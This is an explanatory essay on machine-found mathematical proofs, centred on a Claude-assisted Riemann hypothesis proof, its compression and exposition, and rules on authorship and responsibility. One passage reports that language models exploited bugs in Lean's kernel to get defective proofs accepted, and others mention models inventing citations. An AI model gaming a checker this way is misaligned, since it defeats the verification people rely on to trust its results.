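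Luke Sernau's team at Anthropic succeeded by rewriting the proof with Claude. Sernau gave only an outline of the method, saying he could not reveal much. He replaced definitions with their contents until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then packed the result up again. Suppose that one file derives x ≤ 5 from 2x ≤ 10, and a distant file starts from x ≤ 5 and derives 2x ≤ 10 again. Each file looks reasonable, but in the flat version the two steps are side by side and both can be removed. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, one of which let the team remove everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a statement about a particular family of number systems.

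The compact, 76,000-line version builds in an hour or two on an ordinary machine, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful one. Software can confirm after every change that the theorem still follows, so an AI system can rewrite a proof aggressively without much risk to its correctness. Software can't confirm that the new version is easier to understand, and the team evidently didn't think the shortest version was the clearest, since they also released a readable one of about 300,000 lines with notes and a guide. Claude wrote all the code and notes under human direction. No mathematician had read the proof through when the team published the code and notes.

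The reduction suggests that the proof belongs to Litt's first kind. Alpöge predicted in a letter quoted by thezvi that others would simplify the proof massively and "likely immediately". The compact version appeared five days later.

### What people can say about the method

Alpöge describes his argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov counted the solutions of equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1 in arithmetic modulo a prime p. The parallel to the Riemann hypothesis here is that the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. He constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree D that isn't zero everywhere has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it has N distinct zeros, each repeated m times, then N is at most D/m.

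Mathematicians recognize repeated zeros by differentiating, but they can't differentiate a whole number. Alpöge instead uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link stands in for one repetition. He credits Claude with proposing √X links for a sum over the primes up to X. This length is natural because the Riemann hypothesis implies that the suitably weighted total of the primes up to X differs from its expected value by not much more than √X.

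Michael Rubinstein, who also checked the compact version, has given the fullest outline so far. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, he sets out the argument in 15 steps, and it connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be large. The same conflict appears in whole numbers, where a number divisible by 1,024 and smaller than 1,000 in absolute value has to be 0. Divisibility plays the role that repeated zeros play in Stepanov's method. A student can follow this part, but most of the proof is spent showing that the right objects exist.

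Specialists have had longer to study OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which the company announced on 6 October. The name usually refers to the claim that, for some fixed number c below 1, no zero of the zeta function has real part greater than c. The full hypothesis puts c at 1/2. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof uses many things that people "had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Specialists could therefore recognize its pieces, much as number theorists did with the unit-distance disproof. At first glance, Keating thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different. He commented in the week of the release, before anyone had published a shorter version.

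### Writing it out for people

According to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that mathematicians working together could shorten the Riemann proof to under 10,000 readable pages, and possibly under 1,000. Written accounts of very different lengths soon followed. Techno-Science and Root.cz describe long ones, and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports a short one by Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley.

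| Account | Pages | What to know before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's draft of 22 November | 265 | Incomplete, with several intermediate results still to prove readably |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 | Written largely with AI, without a full independent review |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's version | 1,155 | The same |
| Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, 2 December | 6 | Draws on Alpöge's code, Sernau's shortened version and Rubinstein's exposition |

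A Zagreb team led by Siniša Slijepčević also produced an account within days, using its own AI platform, Aleph. He told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that it seemed to be the first written account of the whole proof, and that giving the argument a more understandable logical structure mattered more than translating it into prose.

The six-page account can give the plan of the proof and its most important idea, but a reader who doubts a step will need one of the longer versions or the code. Someone checking a step in the 1,687 pages may not know whether that step matters. Rubinstein's draft falls between the two, and its gaps are useful because they show where the human account still depends on the machine's.

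People have also begun to ask how widely the method applies. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of two classes of number systems, totally real fields and CM fields. Its Lean code assumes three outside theorems as axioms. An independent check found that the code compiles and uses exactly those three, but Root.cz notes that someone still has to confirm that the axioms match the published theorems. Even if they do, Hooley's theorem about decimal expansions would remain conditional, because it needs number systems outside both classes.

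### Can AI do the explaining?

Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes that AI will surpass people at interpreting proofs as well as finding them. In the interviews recorded before the Riemann announcement, he described language models explaining things he hadn't known, even in his own field. That is encouraging, but those things were probably already in papers and textbooks, where people had worked out what mattered, and a new proof has no such literature.

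The evidence on new proofs is mixed. Arul Shankar found OpenAI's unit-distance paper "quite well written up", though people had helped to revise it. In the First Proof tests, even systems that got the mathematics right often received poor marks for exposition. Tao agrees with the referees that AI-written proofs hurry past the important parts, and adds that they sometimes obscure those parts. Alpöge warned that his own account of Claude's steps, which he took from a machine-written summary, might make no sense. None of this measures how often AI explanations are wrong. Nobody could measure that yet for the Riemann proof, because there is no agreed human account to compare them with.

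The simplest way to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one is to match each step of the prose to a theorem in the Lean code, which the longer accounts of the Riemann proof make possible. This will catch an invented lemma, but it will miss an explanation that describes every step correctly while presenting a routine one as the key.

Readers can test an explanation by checking whether the same reasoning would also prove something false. Suppose a model's explanation is that the unit-distance disproof works "because it replaces Erdős's grid with a richer number system". This describes part of the proof accurately, but it also implies that a single richer system should be enough, and Sawin showed that a single system only gives Erdős's bound again. A faithful explanation has to include the fact that the systems keep growing while the primes stay small.

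Number theorists have a test of this kind for the Riemann hypothesis. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied a function that shares the zeta function's best-known symmetry, which relates its values at s and 1 − s. Unlike the zeros the hypothesis describes, some of this function's zeros lie off the central line. Any explanation that relies only on the symmetry must be wrong, because it would apply to this function too. A reader can ask an AI system or a person where the new argument breaks down for the Davenport–Heilbronn function. This is the "say where it breaks" question from the ability account of understanding, and the reader can look for the answer in the code.

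Comparing independent accounts may also help. If the same idea is central to both Rubinstein's draft, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and the Zagreb team's account, that is some reason to trust them. The reason is weaker than it would be with two human authors, because the models may have misread the proof in the same way and one account may have drawn on the other.

### Who does the work, and for what reward?

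So far, established mathematicians, company employees and volunteers have done most of the explaining. OpenAI approached the nine mathematicians who wrote the unit-distance paper. Litt, for example, checked the proof because Sellke and Sawhney asked him to. Wood points out that without the model's claimed proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to bring such a group together. OpenAI has 722 manuscripts, and there won't be nine such people to explain each one.

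The volunteers on the Riemann proof had less support. One of them wrote that he had rebuilt about 70% of it in 35,000 lines, using a $100 ChatGPT plan, before Sernau's team, which had far greater resources, published first. Licensing also mattered. Alpöge released his code without a license, which left it unclear what others could do with it, whereas anyone may use, change and redistribute Sernau's versions.

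Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Whether or not that is fair, the release left other people with months of work, and Alpöge will be remembered for the theorem no matter who ends up explaining it.

*The fall of the theorem economy*, an April 2026 essay by the mathematician David Bessis, addresses this imbalance. Tao cites it for the argument that mathematics needs to move away from an economy based mainly on producing proofs. He agrees, and wants less credit to go to being first to solve a problem and more to exposition, refereeing and the slow work of putting results into their final form. Journals currently rely on volunteer referees, who get little recognition, and hiring committees and prize juries still use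 criteria designed for a time when proofs were scarce.

Ankur Moitra of MIT, another of the mathematicians interviewed before the announcement, expected the value of theorems to fall less far. He thought that some kinds of problem solving would become easy and earn less respect, but that the methods needed for the largest problems might keep their value. The work on the unit-distance proof partly supports him, since Sawin's better exponent is both a new theorem and a good guide to how the method works.

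Another, more practical objection to Bessis's proposal is that no program can tell whether an exposition has made anyone understand, whereas a hiring committee can count theorems and Lean can check them. Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. If it becomes good at exposition too, a university that rewards people for written explanations will receive a great many. It would then need something like Tao's test of an expert-level talk to find out which authors understood what they submitted.

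## What do current rules require of the person who signs?

The written rules for authors mostly require a paper to have a human author who declares the software used and takes responsibility for mistakes. Few require that person to understand the proof, and none includes the test Tao suggests, giving an expert-level talk.

### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of 2 June 2026 is the closest thing mathematicians have to a common code. It began at a September 2025 conference in Leiden of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A smaller working group then spent eight months on the text. The International Mathematical Union, the worldwide federation of national mathematics organizations, endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed. Of its 23 recommendations, 11 are for individual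 mathematicians, eight for mathematical organizations and research funders, and four for policymakers. A recommendation becomes binding only when a journal, society or funder adopts it. Christoph Sorger, the Union's secretary general, wrote that he didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, according to Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics*.

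The firmest clause covers correctness. When authors use automated techniques in published research, responsibility for the arguments, results and citations "remains exclusively with the human authors", so they can't blame a model for a false lemma or an invented reference. A companion clause reserves credit for people. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 fit neither clause well, because OpenAI credited the mathematical arguments to its model and took responsibility for the proofs as a company.

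Authors should also include a section on the language models, proof assistants and other mathematical software they used. Someone who checked the theorem about even numbers in Lean would have to mention Lean. Tao comments that the most important outcome to avoid is authors hiding their use of AI because they fear criticism from their peers.

Attribution takes more effort because models often return ideas without their sources. Authors should search for those sources and, if they can't trace them satisfactorily, say so in the paper. For the unit-distance disproof, authors would have had to look for work such as Ellenberg and Venkatesh's counting argument, even if the model's output never cited it. To help referees, authors should give precise references and supply formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate".

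The Leiden Declaration lists understanding among the values of mathematics but not among the duties of authors. Its nearest recommendation is that organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. An author would probably not go against any of the 11 recommendations for individuals by releasing a proof that a kernel has accepted, admitting to not following it, and agreeing to answer for any errors.

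### Journals and societies

Many journals take their rules on authorship from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors in all fields. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) adopted COPE's February 2023 statement and reproduces it in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Under this statement, an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Human authors have to disclose which tool they used and how, and are responsible for whatever it produced. COPE mainly had writing aids in mind, and its disclosure rule covers writing, images and data but doesn't mention finding a proof.

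The rules in the London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2025, require authors to declare any use of AI, including for generating ideas and for constructing or verifying proofs. Authors must name the tool, describe what it did, and check the accuracy of their article before submitting it. The editor and the Society decide whether a particular use was acceptable, so an author who breaks the rules presumably risks rejection. The Society is also willing to publish computer-aided proofs and has separate guidance for them.

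The same rules are much stricter for referees. Referees and editors commit misconduct if they upload a submitted manuscript to an AI tool. They may use AI only to polish the wording of a report they have already written. The likely reason is confidentiality, since an upload would send unpublished work to an outside company. Referees therefore may not use a model to look for mistakes in a proof, even though the rules allow a model to write the entire proof.

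This conflicts with other people's plans for handling the surge in papers. Tao can imagine journals using AI to flag submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition, though he wants to keep human referees. A journal of the London Mathematical Society would have to change its rules before it could try this. A referee for the Society can still run Lean on an author's code, because Lean's kernel is not an AI tool, but can't show an AI model the manuscript and ask whether the theorem as written matches the formal statement.

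### arXiv's ban and its monthly limit

Mathematicians usually post a paper on arXiv, a free preprint server, long before a journal publishes it. Authors there may use AI but must report any significant use, and they can't list a model as an author. By signing, each author takes full responsibility for the whole paper, however they produced it.

Under a penalty arXiv introduced in May 2026, authors face a one-year ban if their paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check a model's output, according to The Decoder. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only if they have passed peer review. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", CERN Courier (2026) reports. Examples are a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers.

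Such evidence shows that nobody read the text carefully, but a paper without it may still be wrong. In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT used a theorem that holds at almost every point as if it held at every point. A moderator who found that proof on arXiv would have no grounds for a ban. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Researchers also told Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section and announced the penalty, that someone could abuse it by falsely listing a co-author. The person listed could be banned if every author answers for the whole paper.

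arXiv then limited how much anyone can submit. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports. The latest month also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Since 1 October 2026 each submitter may post two papers a month. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what authors who use advanced AI should do.

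The limit applies to the submitter, not to every author, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blog, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. The limit would still have been a serious obstacle to OpenAI's October release, because one person posting two manuscripts a month would need 30 years to submit all 722.

### Riehl's norm

Emily Riehl, a category theorist at Johns Hopkins University and a journal editor, would require much more. In her view, peer review works partly because human mathematicians are careful about claiming to have a proof. Models aren't, and she warns that "all of it looks good", including the text that is wrong. Riehl, in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, therefore proposes that mathematicians shouldn't count an artificially generated text as a proof unless it meets these conditions:

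- The text is in natural language and comes with a formalization of all its definitions, theorems and proofs.
- The proof assistant has accepted the formalization, and human experts have vetted both it and the text.

Alpöge's release of 20 November would have failed because his four-page note fell far short of a full account of the argument, although the code passed the kernel. More than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts would also fail, because they have no Lean code.

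The unit-distance disproof is a harder case. Specialists had checked OpenAI's paper by the time it appeared on 20 May, but there was no Lean version until late June. Under Riehl's norm, the machine's text was not a proof for those five weeks. Alon and his colleagues' version was a human text about the same argument, so the norm wouldn't apply and their text could count as a proof at once. Treating the two texts differently is defensible if the norm is meant to protect referees from machine-written prose, but it is odd as an account of what a proof is.

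The norm is also hard to apply because it depends on who wrote the text, which readers can't reliably tell. Vetting would be hard too. Timothy Chow remarked on Lean's forum that an average referee would struggle to match a Lean theorem to the one in a preprint, which applies directly to the second condition. A formalization doesn't guarantee quick refereeing either. Riehl mentions that her own 87-page paper, submitted with proofs checked in the proof assistant Agda, was still waiting for a report.

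She acknowledges that support for formalization was a minority position and that some subfields are much harder to formalize than others. If Mathlib lacks a subject's basic definitions, an author has to build them before any machine-written theorem about it can count. She accepts that high standards will slow progress at first, but thinks they will make AI mathematics more reliable in the long run.

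Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice", with experts in each subject guiding the shared libraries. The recommendation came from thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met at Harvard on 22–23 October. It is milder than Riehl's norm because it leaves room for a machine-found proof that people have checked only by reading.

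### Explanations, prompts and formalizations

In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (6 August 2026), Axel Boldt of Metropolitan State University in Minnesota writes that the Leiden recommendations leave out two essential requirements. He wants authors to publish the exact prompts and software behind a machine-found result, and to provide a formalization in every case. He also expects them to write an explanation themselves.

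The explanation should make up for the machine's uneven exposition and cover why the result matters, how it connects to other problems and where research might go next. Boldt writes that accepting full responsibility for correctness "necessitates a complete understanding of all arguments". The Leiden text does not draw this conclusion, and authors who rely on a proof assistant's kernel to check their proofs would dispute it.

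He argues for publishing prompts because prompting could otherwise become a secret art, like alchemy or the solution of the cubic equation, which some sixteenth-century mathematicians kept to themselves. He gives OpenAI's July 2026 proof of the cycle double cover conjecture as a good example. The conjecture says that if no single link holds two parts of a network together, some collection of cycles passes through every link exactly twice. OpenAI released the whole two-page prompt, which had independent agents pursue different approaches in parallel and adversarial agents check their work. Other mathematicians can imitate this method, but OpenAI didn't name the version of the model.

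Even with all this information, a second run of the model may give a different answer. Boldt compares this to chemistry, where researchers describe their set-up in detail even though chance affects the outcome, and others repeat the experiment several times. The comparison fails when the model is internal to a company, because outsiders cannot repeat the run. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can run the model behind the October manuscripts.

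Boldt doesn't expect formalization to give certainty. He notes that language models have found bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers that let the models get defective proofs accepted, and he cites a report of 1 August 2026 by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, on one such bug in the kernel. He still considers a formalized proof much more likely to be correct than a long, unfamiliar prose argument. He would like the code to meet Mathlib's standards but doesn't require it, since few authors know how to meet them.

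Authors might object that other mathematicians don't face these demands. Boldt answers that people who report a model's results do substantially less work and should face a higher burden of proof, partly to protect referees from large numbers of poor papers. That reasoning is fair for someone who typed one prompt but weaker for someone who spent a year steering a model. The extra burden also gives authors a reason to hide their use of AI, which is what Tao most wants to avoid.

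### When nobody understands the proof

Most rules assume that a paper has an author who could in principle understand it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) also considers papers without such an author. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, formed the group after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. More than 600 mathematicians responded to its request for advice.

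AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) sets out two routes. A mathematician who fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands the result yet, the AI company should have its models search the literature and rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper. The company should disclose the model, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken, the estimated cost and how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. As far as possible, it should also supply a formal proof. It should help pay for people to understand the result, through existing non-profit bodies that decide where the money goes.

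AGMAI can't enforce any of this. It is unpaid and has no decision-making power at any company, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI said that it had drawn on the group's advice for its October release. Peter Woit of Columbia University wrote in *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI had "completely ignored" it, and complained that AGMAI left the mathematical community to judge instead of giving a verdict. Woit overstates his case, since OpenAI supplied many Lean proofs and said how many problems it had tried. But OpenAI went against the group's first request, to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use.

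| Rule or proposal | Correctness | Understanding | Disclosure | Formal proof | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Authors answer for it | A value, not a duty | Tools | Where feasible and appropriate | None |
| arXiv | Authors answer for it | Not required | Significant use of AI | Not required | One-year ban for unchecked output |
| AMS, following COPE | Authors answer for it | Not required | Tool and how authors used it | Not required | Left to the journal |
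| London Mathematical Society | Authors must check it | Not required | Any AI use, including in proofs | Not required | Editor decides |
| AGMAI | Author or company answers for it | Required, or the company supports it | Model, prompts, time and cost | As far as possible | None |
| Riehl | Kernel and referees check it | Not stated | Not stated | Required | Text doesn't count as a proof |
| Boldt | Authors answer for it | Required | Model, prompts and software | Required | None |

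The rules that carry real penalties don't require authors to understand their papers. This is partly because an editor or moderator can show that a reference doesn't exist, but would have to question an author at length to show that they don't understand the paper.

### The Clay Institute's million dollars

The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for the Millennium Prizes include no direct test of the author either. The institute doesn't accept submissions. A solution normally has to appear in a refereed journal of worldwide repute, at least two years have to pass, and mathematicians around the world have to generally accept it. The institute then decides whether to consider it for the prize. The rules don't mention formal proofs, and the institute's president has said that they come from a "pre-AI era".

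It isn't obvious what a journal would publish for the Riemann hypothesis. Referees can't read Alpöge's code, and the longest prose accounts haven't had a full independent review. If a journal did publish a suitable account in March 2027, the institute could consider it in March 2029 at the earliest.

The two years give readers time to find mistakes, which adds little to what the kernels have already established about the formal theorem. They also give people time to work out and explain the argument, which could matter more here. "General acceptance" could mean acceptance of the theorem or of the proof.

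The only Millennium Prize awarded so far suggests that the institute can be flexible. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture as preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years writing out complete accounts, which helped the proof win acceptance. In 2010 the institute awarded him the prize, which he declined. However, Perelman already understood his own argument, unlike Alpöge in November.

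### Registries and unsigned proofs

A registry of formal proofs could record the computer checks separately from a journal's judgment. Tao lists one such registry, Palomar, among the new projects that illustrate the infrastructure he thinks mathematics will need. A registry's automated checks can certify only that a particular version of the code compiles, that it proves the registered statement, and which axioms it uses. An entry could also include a human sign-off by naming the person who read the formal statement and judged that it matches the intended theorem.

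AGMAI says a useful deposit would contain a challenge file for comparator, a copyright header and, ideally, data matching each part of the prose to the code. The header would have avoided the uncertainty over Alpöge's unlicensed files, and the matching data would make the job easier for the average referee Chow describes. The group also wants results to go to repositories that no AI company controls and that provide permanent identifiers and a record of later changes. Two days after this recommendation, arXiv, the most obvious place for such results, introduced its limit of two papers a month.

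By August 2026 the online database of Erdős problems contained dozens of AI-generated submissions. Tao writes that no expert had volunteered to verify a substantial number of them, and that several submitters had said they weren't qualified to do so themselves. To post the same proofs on arXiv as authors, these submitters would have to accept full responsibility for them. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* describes one alternative, Hexagon, a site for AI-generated "pre-preprints" that people still need to verify and understand.

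## Can someone answer for a proof they did not find?

Some people sent the Erdős problems database proofs that they couldn't check themselves. Even they could promise to answer for those proofs, but the value of the promise depends on what it commits them to do.

### Credit, correction and defense

Gamburd observes that publishing a theorem used to announce the result, identify the people behind it and show that they understood it. Nobody had to separate these functions, because for three centuries only someone who had understood a deep theorem could produce one. When a machine produces the proof, readers have to ask whether the signer deserves credit for finding it, will correct or withdraw it if it is wrong, and can defend it under questioning.

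Suppose you copy the short Lean proof about even numbers from ZIB's website and post it with a link to the source. You didn't find the proof, and you may not know what `obtain` does. You can still promise to take the page down if a reader points out that ℕ has turned into ℚ, and keep that promise. Journal editors are in a similar position. They didn't find the theorems they publish and usually couldn't lecture on them, but they have to make sure the journal corrects or retracts any that are wrong.

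Someone can become answerable for a proof by signing for it, because people acquire duties by accepting them. Signing does not make that person the proof's discoverer or enable them to explain it.

A signer may still be unable to keep the promise if it includes repairing the proof. A signer can withdraw a proof once convinced of a mistake, or by trusting someone who is, but a repair requires somebody to understand the argument around the mistake. When OpenAI had to correct manuscripts from its October release, it had staff and a model to do the work. A person who had copied one of those proofs could have withdrawn it but probably not repaired it. Boldt's demand that signers understand every argument is right for repairs, but too strong for someone who promises only to publish the evidence, answer objections to it and withdraw the claim if the evidence fails.

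### Hardwig on relying on others

In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. It reported the lifetime of a type of particle, and no one author could have done all the work or judged all of it. Hardwig's argument, in outline, is this:

1. B has good reasons to believe a claim.
2. A has good reasons to believe that B has them.
3. So A has good reasons to believe the claim, even if A doesn't know B's reasons and couldn't follow them.

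He concluded that relying on an expert can be more rational than thinking a question through for oneself. This is hard to reconcile with the usual idea that knowing something means having the evidence for it. If no author has all the evidence for the particle's lifetime, then either a person can know the lifetime without all the evidence, or the team knows it even though no member does.

In 1991 Hardwig argued that a reader who relies on a paper must trust its author to be truthful, competent, careful in that particular piece of work, and realistic about the limits of what they know. The reader can't confirm all this from the paper, since a careless or dishonest paper can look like a good one. One of his examples was Louis de Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, a claim about the coefficients of certain power series. De Branges had reduced the conjecture to an inequality he couldn't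 prove. His colleague Walter Gautschi tested many cases by computer and then telephoned Richard Askey, who recognized the inequality as one that he and George Gasper had published in 1976. De Branges had also announced mistaken proofs before, and specialists were slow to read his long manuscript. In 1984 he defended the proof before a seminar in Leningrad, which confirmed it.

The number of people who can do such checking has since shrunk in many subjects. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes research areas with fewer than a dozen specialists.

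### Finite simple groups and unread theorems

The classification of finite simple groups is the largest case of such dependence in mathematics before AI. A group is a system of operations, such as the rotations of a regular polygon. The six rotations of a hexagon can be broken down into a group of two and a group of three, but the five rotations of a pentagon can't be broken down because 5 is prime. Groups that can't be broken down are called simple, and the classification states that every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof takes up roughly 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors, and probably nobody has read all of it.

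Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. One part of it, on quasithin groups, relied on an unfinished typescript by Geoffrey Mason of about 800 pages. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied a full proof of that part only in 2004, in two volumes totaling over 1,200 pages. That year, Aschbacher admitted that he had for some time often called the classification a theorem while knowing that, formally, it wasn't one.

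Other mathematicians had meanwhile cited the classification in their own proofs. By Hardwig's argument, this was reasonable because they had good grounds for trusting the specialists. But the specialists had been too optimistic about the state of their own work. Hardwig's list requires experts to assess their own work accurately, and outsiders find that condition the hardest to judge. Aschbacher and Smith could complete the proof because they understood the subject well enough to write the missing volumes.

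Co-authors depend on each other in the same way. If an analyst and an algebraist write a paper together, each may be unable to check the other's half. Under medical journals' rules, each author agrees to see that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved, even parts they lack the expertise to check. Each should also know which co-author is responsible for which part. Mathematicians usually list their names alphabetically and don't record who proved what, so a reader with a question about Lemma 4 can't tell whom to ask.

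Citing an unread theorem carries the same risk. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, recalled that several groups had studied a paper he wrote in 1993 and used it in their own work before he found a mistake in a key lemma at the end of the decade. He thought people seldom check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it resembles arguments they know to be right. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that a theorem of Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov was false, but Voevodsky wasn't convinced until 2013. He was credited with the theorem and could defend the paper, and his skill in doing so may have delayed the correction by 15 years.

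### When the expert is a machine

A language model fits Hardwig's conditions badly. People can at least measure its competence, as First Proof did, but the false citations that First Proof's referees found show that a competent model can still be careless or misjudge what it has proved. Models sometimes report gaps in their own proofs, but a reader can't count on that.

Questioning a model about its proof can make someone confident in the result without making them able to defend the argument. The aifails blog post *Even more on AI and math* describes a problem that the blogger, a computer scientist, posed in 2015 and failed to solve. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell got a proof of more than seven pages from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the first try. The blogger works in the area but couldn't see the intuition behind the proof or keep all its notation in his head. He and O'Donnell repeatedly asked the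 AI to look for faults, including by checking many examples, and it found none. The blogger came to believe that the proof was probably correct, but he still found it easier to prove the theorem himself, in two pages, and got a slightly stronger result.

A human author who is questioned about a step can usually say what led to it, but a model questioned in a later session may only produce a new rationalization of the text in front of it. Outsiders may not even know which model to ask. Levent Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude he had used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A model also can't lose a job or a reputation over a false theorem, whereas de Branges had to travel to Leningrad because his record counted against him.

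A formal check largely makes up for this as far as correctness is concerned, because nobody has to trust Claude to be honest or careful if Lean's kernel and several other checkers have accepted every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the remaining risk as unnoticed bugs in all the checkers at once. It omits the risk that the formal statement is wrong. Still, the evidence for the steps of the argument is better than outsiders ever had for the classification of finite simple groups.

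Checking also lets people defend a proof in a limited way without understanding it. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, writes about a self-described physics graduate student who claimed on the day of the release to have found a potentially fatal flaw and insisted three days later that the code didn't prove the hypothesis. Someone who has only run the checkers can ask such a critic to point to an inference the kernel should have rejected or a clause in the formal statement that has the wrong meaning, but can't explain why the method works to someone who sincerely wants to know.

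In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, people divided this labor. According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified Scholze's proof "without fully understanding" it. Scholze could explain the mathematics but had "some small lingering doubts" about whether it was right. Together they could vouch for the theorem and answer questions about it. The Riemann proof had an equivalent of Commelin's team within a day, but nobody who could explain it as Scholze could explain his. If a fault in the checkers ever cast doubt on the result, the people repairing the proof would have to learn it first.

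### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, meaning that they do some harm for which nobody is responsible. He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that changes its behavior by learning, and the machine can't bear responsibility either.

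A doctoral student could spend two years building on a false theorem from a model's flawed proof. If neither the person who typed the prompt nor the company that trained the model foresaw the mistake, then on Matthias's reasoning the student may have nobody to hold responsible for the lost time.

The best reply focuses on the decision to publish. Whoever published the model's text as a theorem controlled that decision and knew that models make mistakes. They answer for publishing it without adequate checks, or without a warning, whether or not they could have predicted the false lemma. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, went further and suggested that a person can close the responsibility gap by agreeing beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. One may object that this only creates a scapegoat, since blaming people for what they couldn't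 prevent is unfair even if they volunteered.

The objection is a strong reason not to blame the signer, but a much weaker reason to excuse the signer from correcting errors. Suppose every checker used on a proof turns out to share a bug nobody knew about. The signer did everything anyone could reasonably ask and deserves no blame, but can still tell readers that the claim no longer stands. If the student loses two years in such a case, nobody is at fault, but the same was true of careful mathematicians who built on Voevodsky's lemma. Machines make the problem worse mainly when they produce theorems that nobody has signed, because then no one has agreed even to post a correction.

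### Alpöge's four pages

Alpöge opens the claim in his note of 20 November with "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". "I believe" presents this as his opinion, which is sensible for a result that no outsider had yet checked. "I have discovered" claims the credit for himself, though he says he was working with Claude. In the next lines, as thezvi quotes them, he drops the hedge and includes Claude in the subject: "Claude and I have also formalized the arguments without assumptions." He could be firm here because outsiders could test the claim.

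He is candid about the limits of his understanding. Mint quotes him as presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The argument can be complete even though he has not mastered the mathematics around it. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies part of that neighborhood as higher-rank automorphic forms, a family of highly symmetric functions. According to Hindustan Times, he followed his warning about his account of Claude's steps by saying that the Lean code should settle any doubt. The code can settle doubts about whether the theorem follows, but not about whether his summary describes the proof correctly.

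The note uses the word "responsible" in a passage about timing. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes Alpöge as "clearly unilaterally responsible" for feeling that he couldn't wait any longer. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before, and he was responding to the suspicion that the company had chosen the date. Taking responsibility for the timing is different from agreeing to withdraw the proof if it fails.

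His division of credit with Claude is generous and hard to verify. The note's timeline acknowledges a competitor's work by starting with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. But he says Claude compiled that timeline, so the main record of Claude's contribution comes partly from Claude itself.

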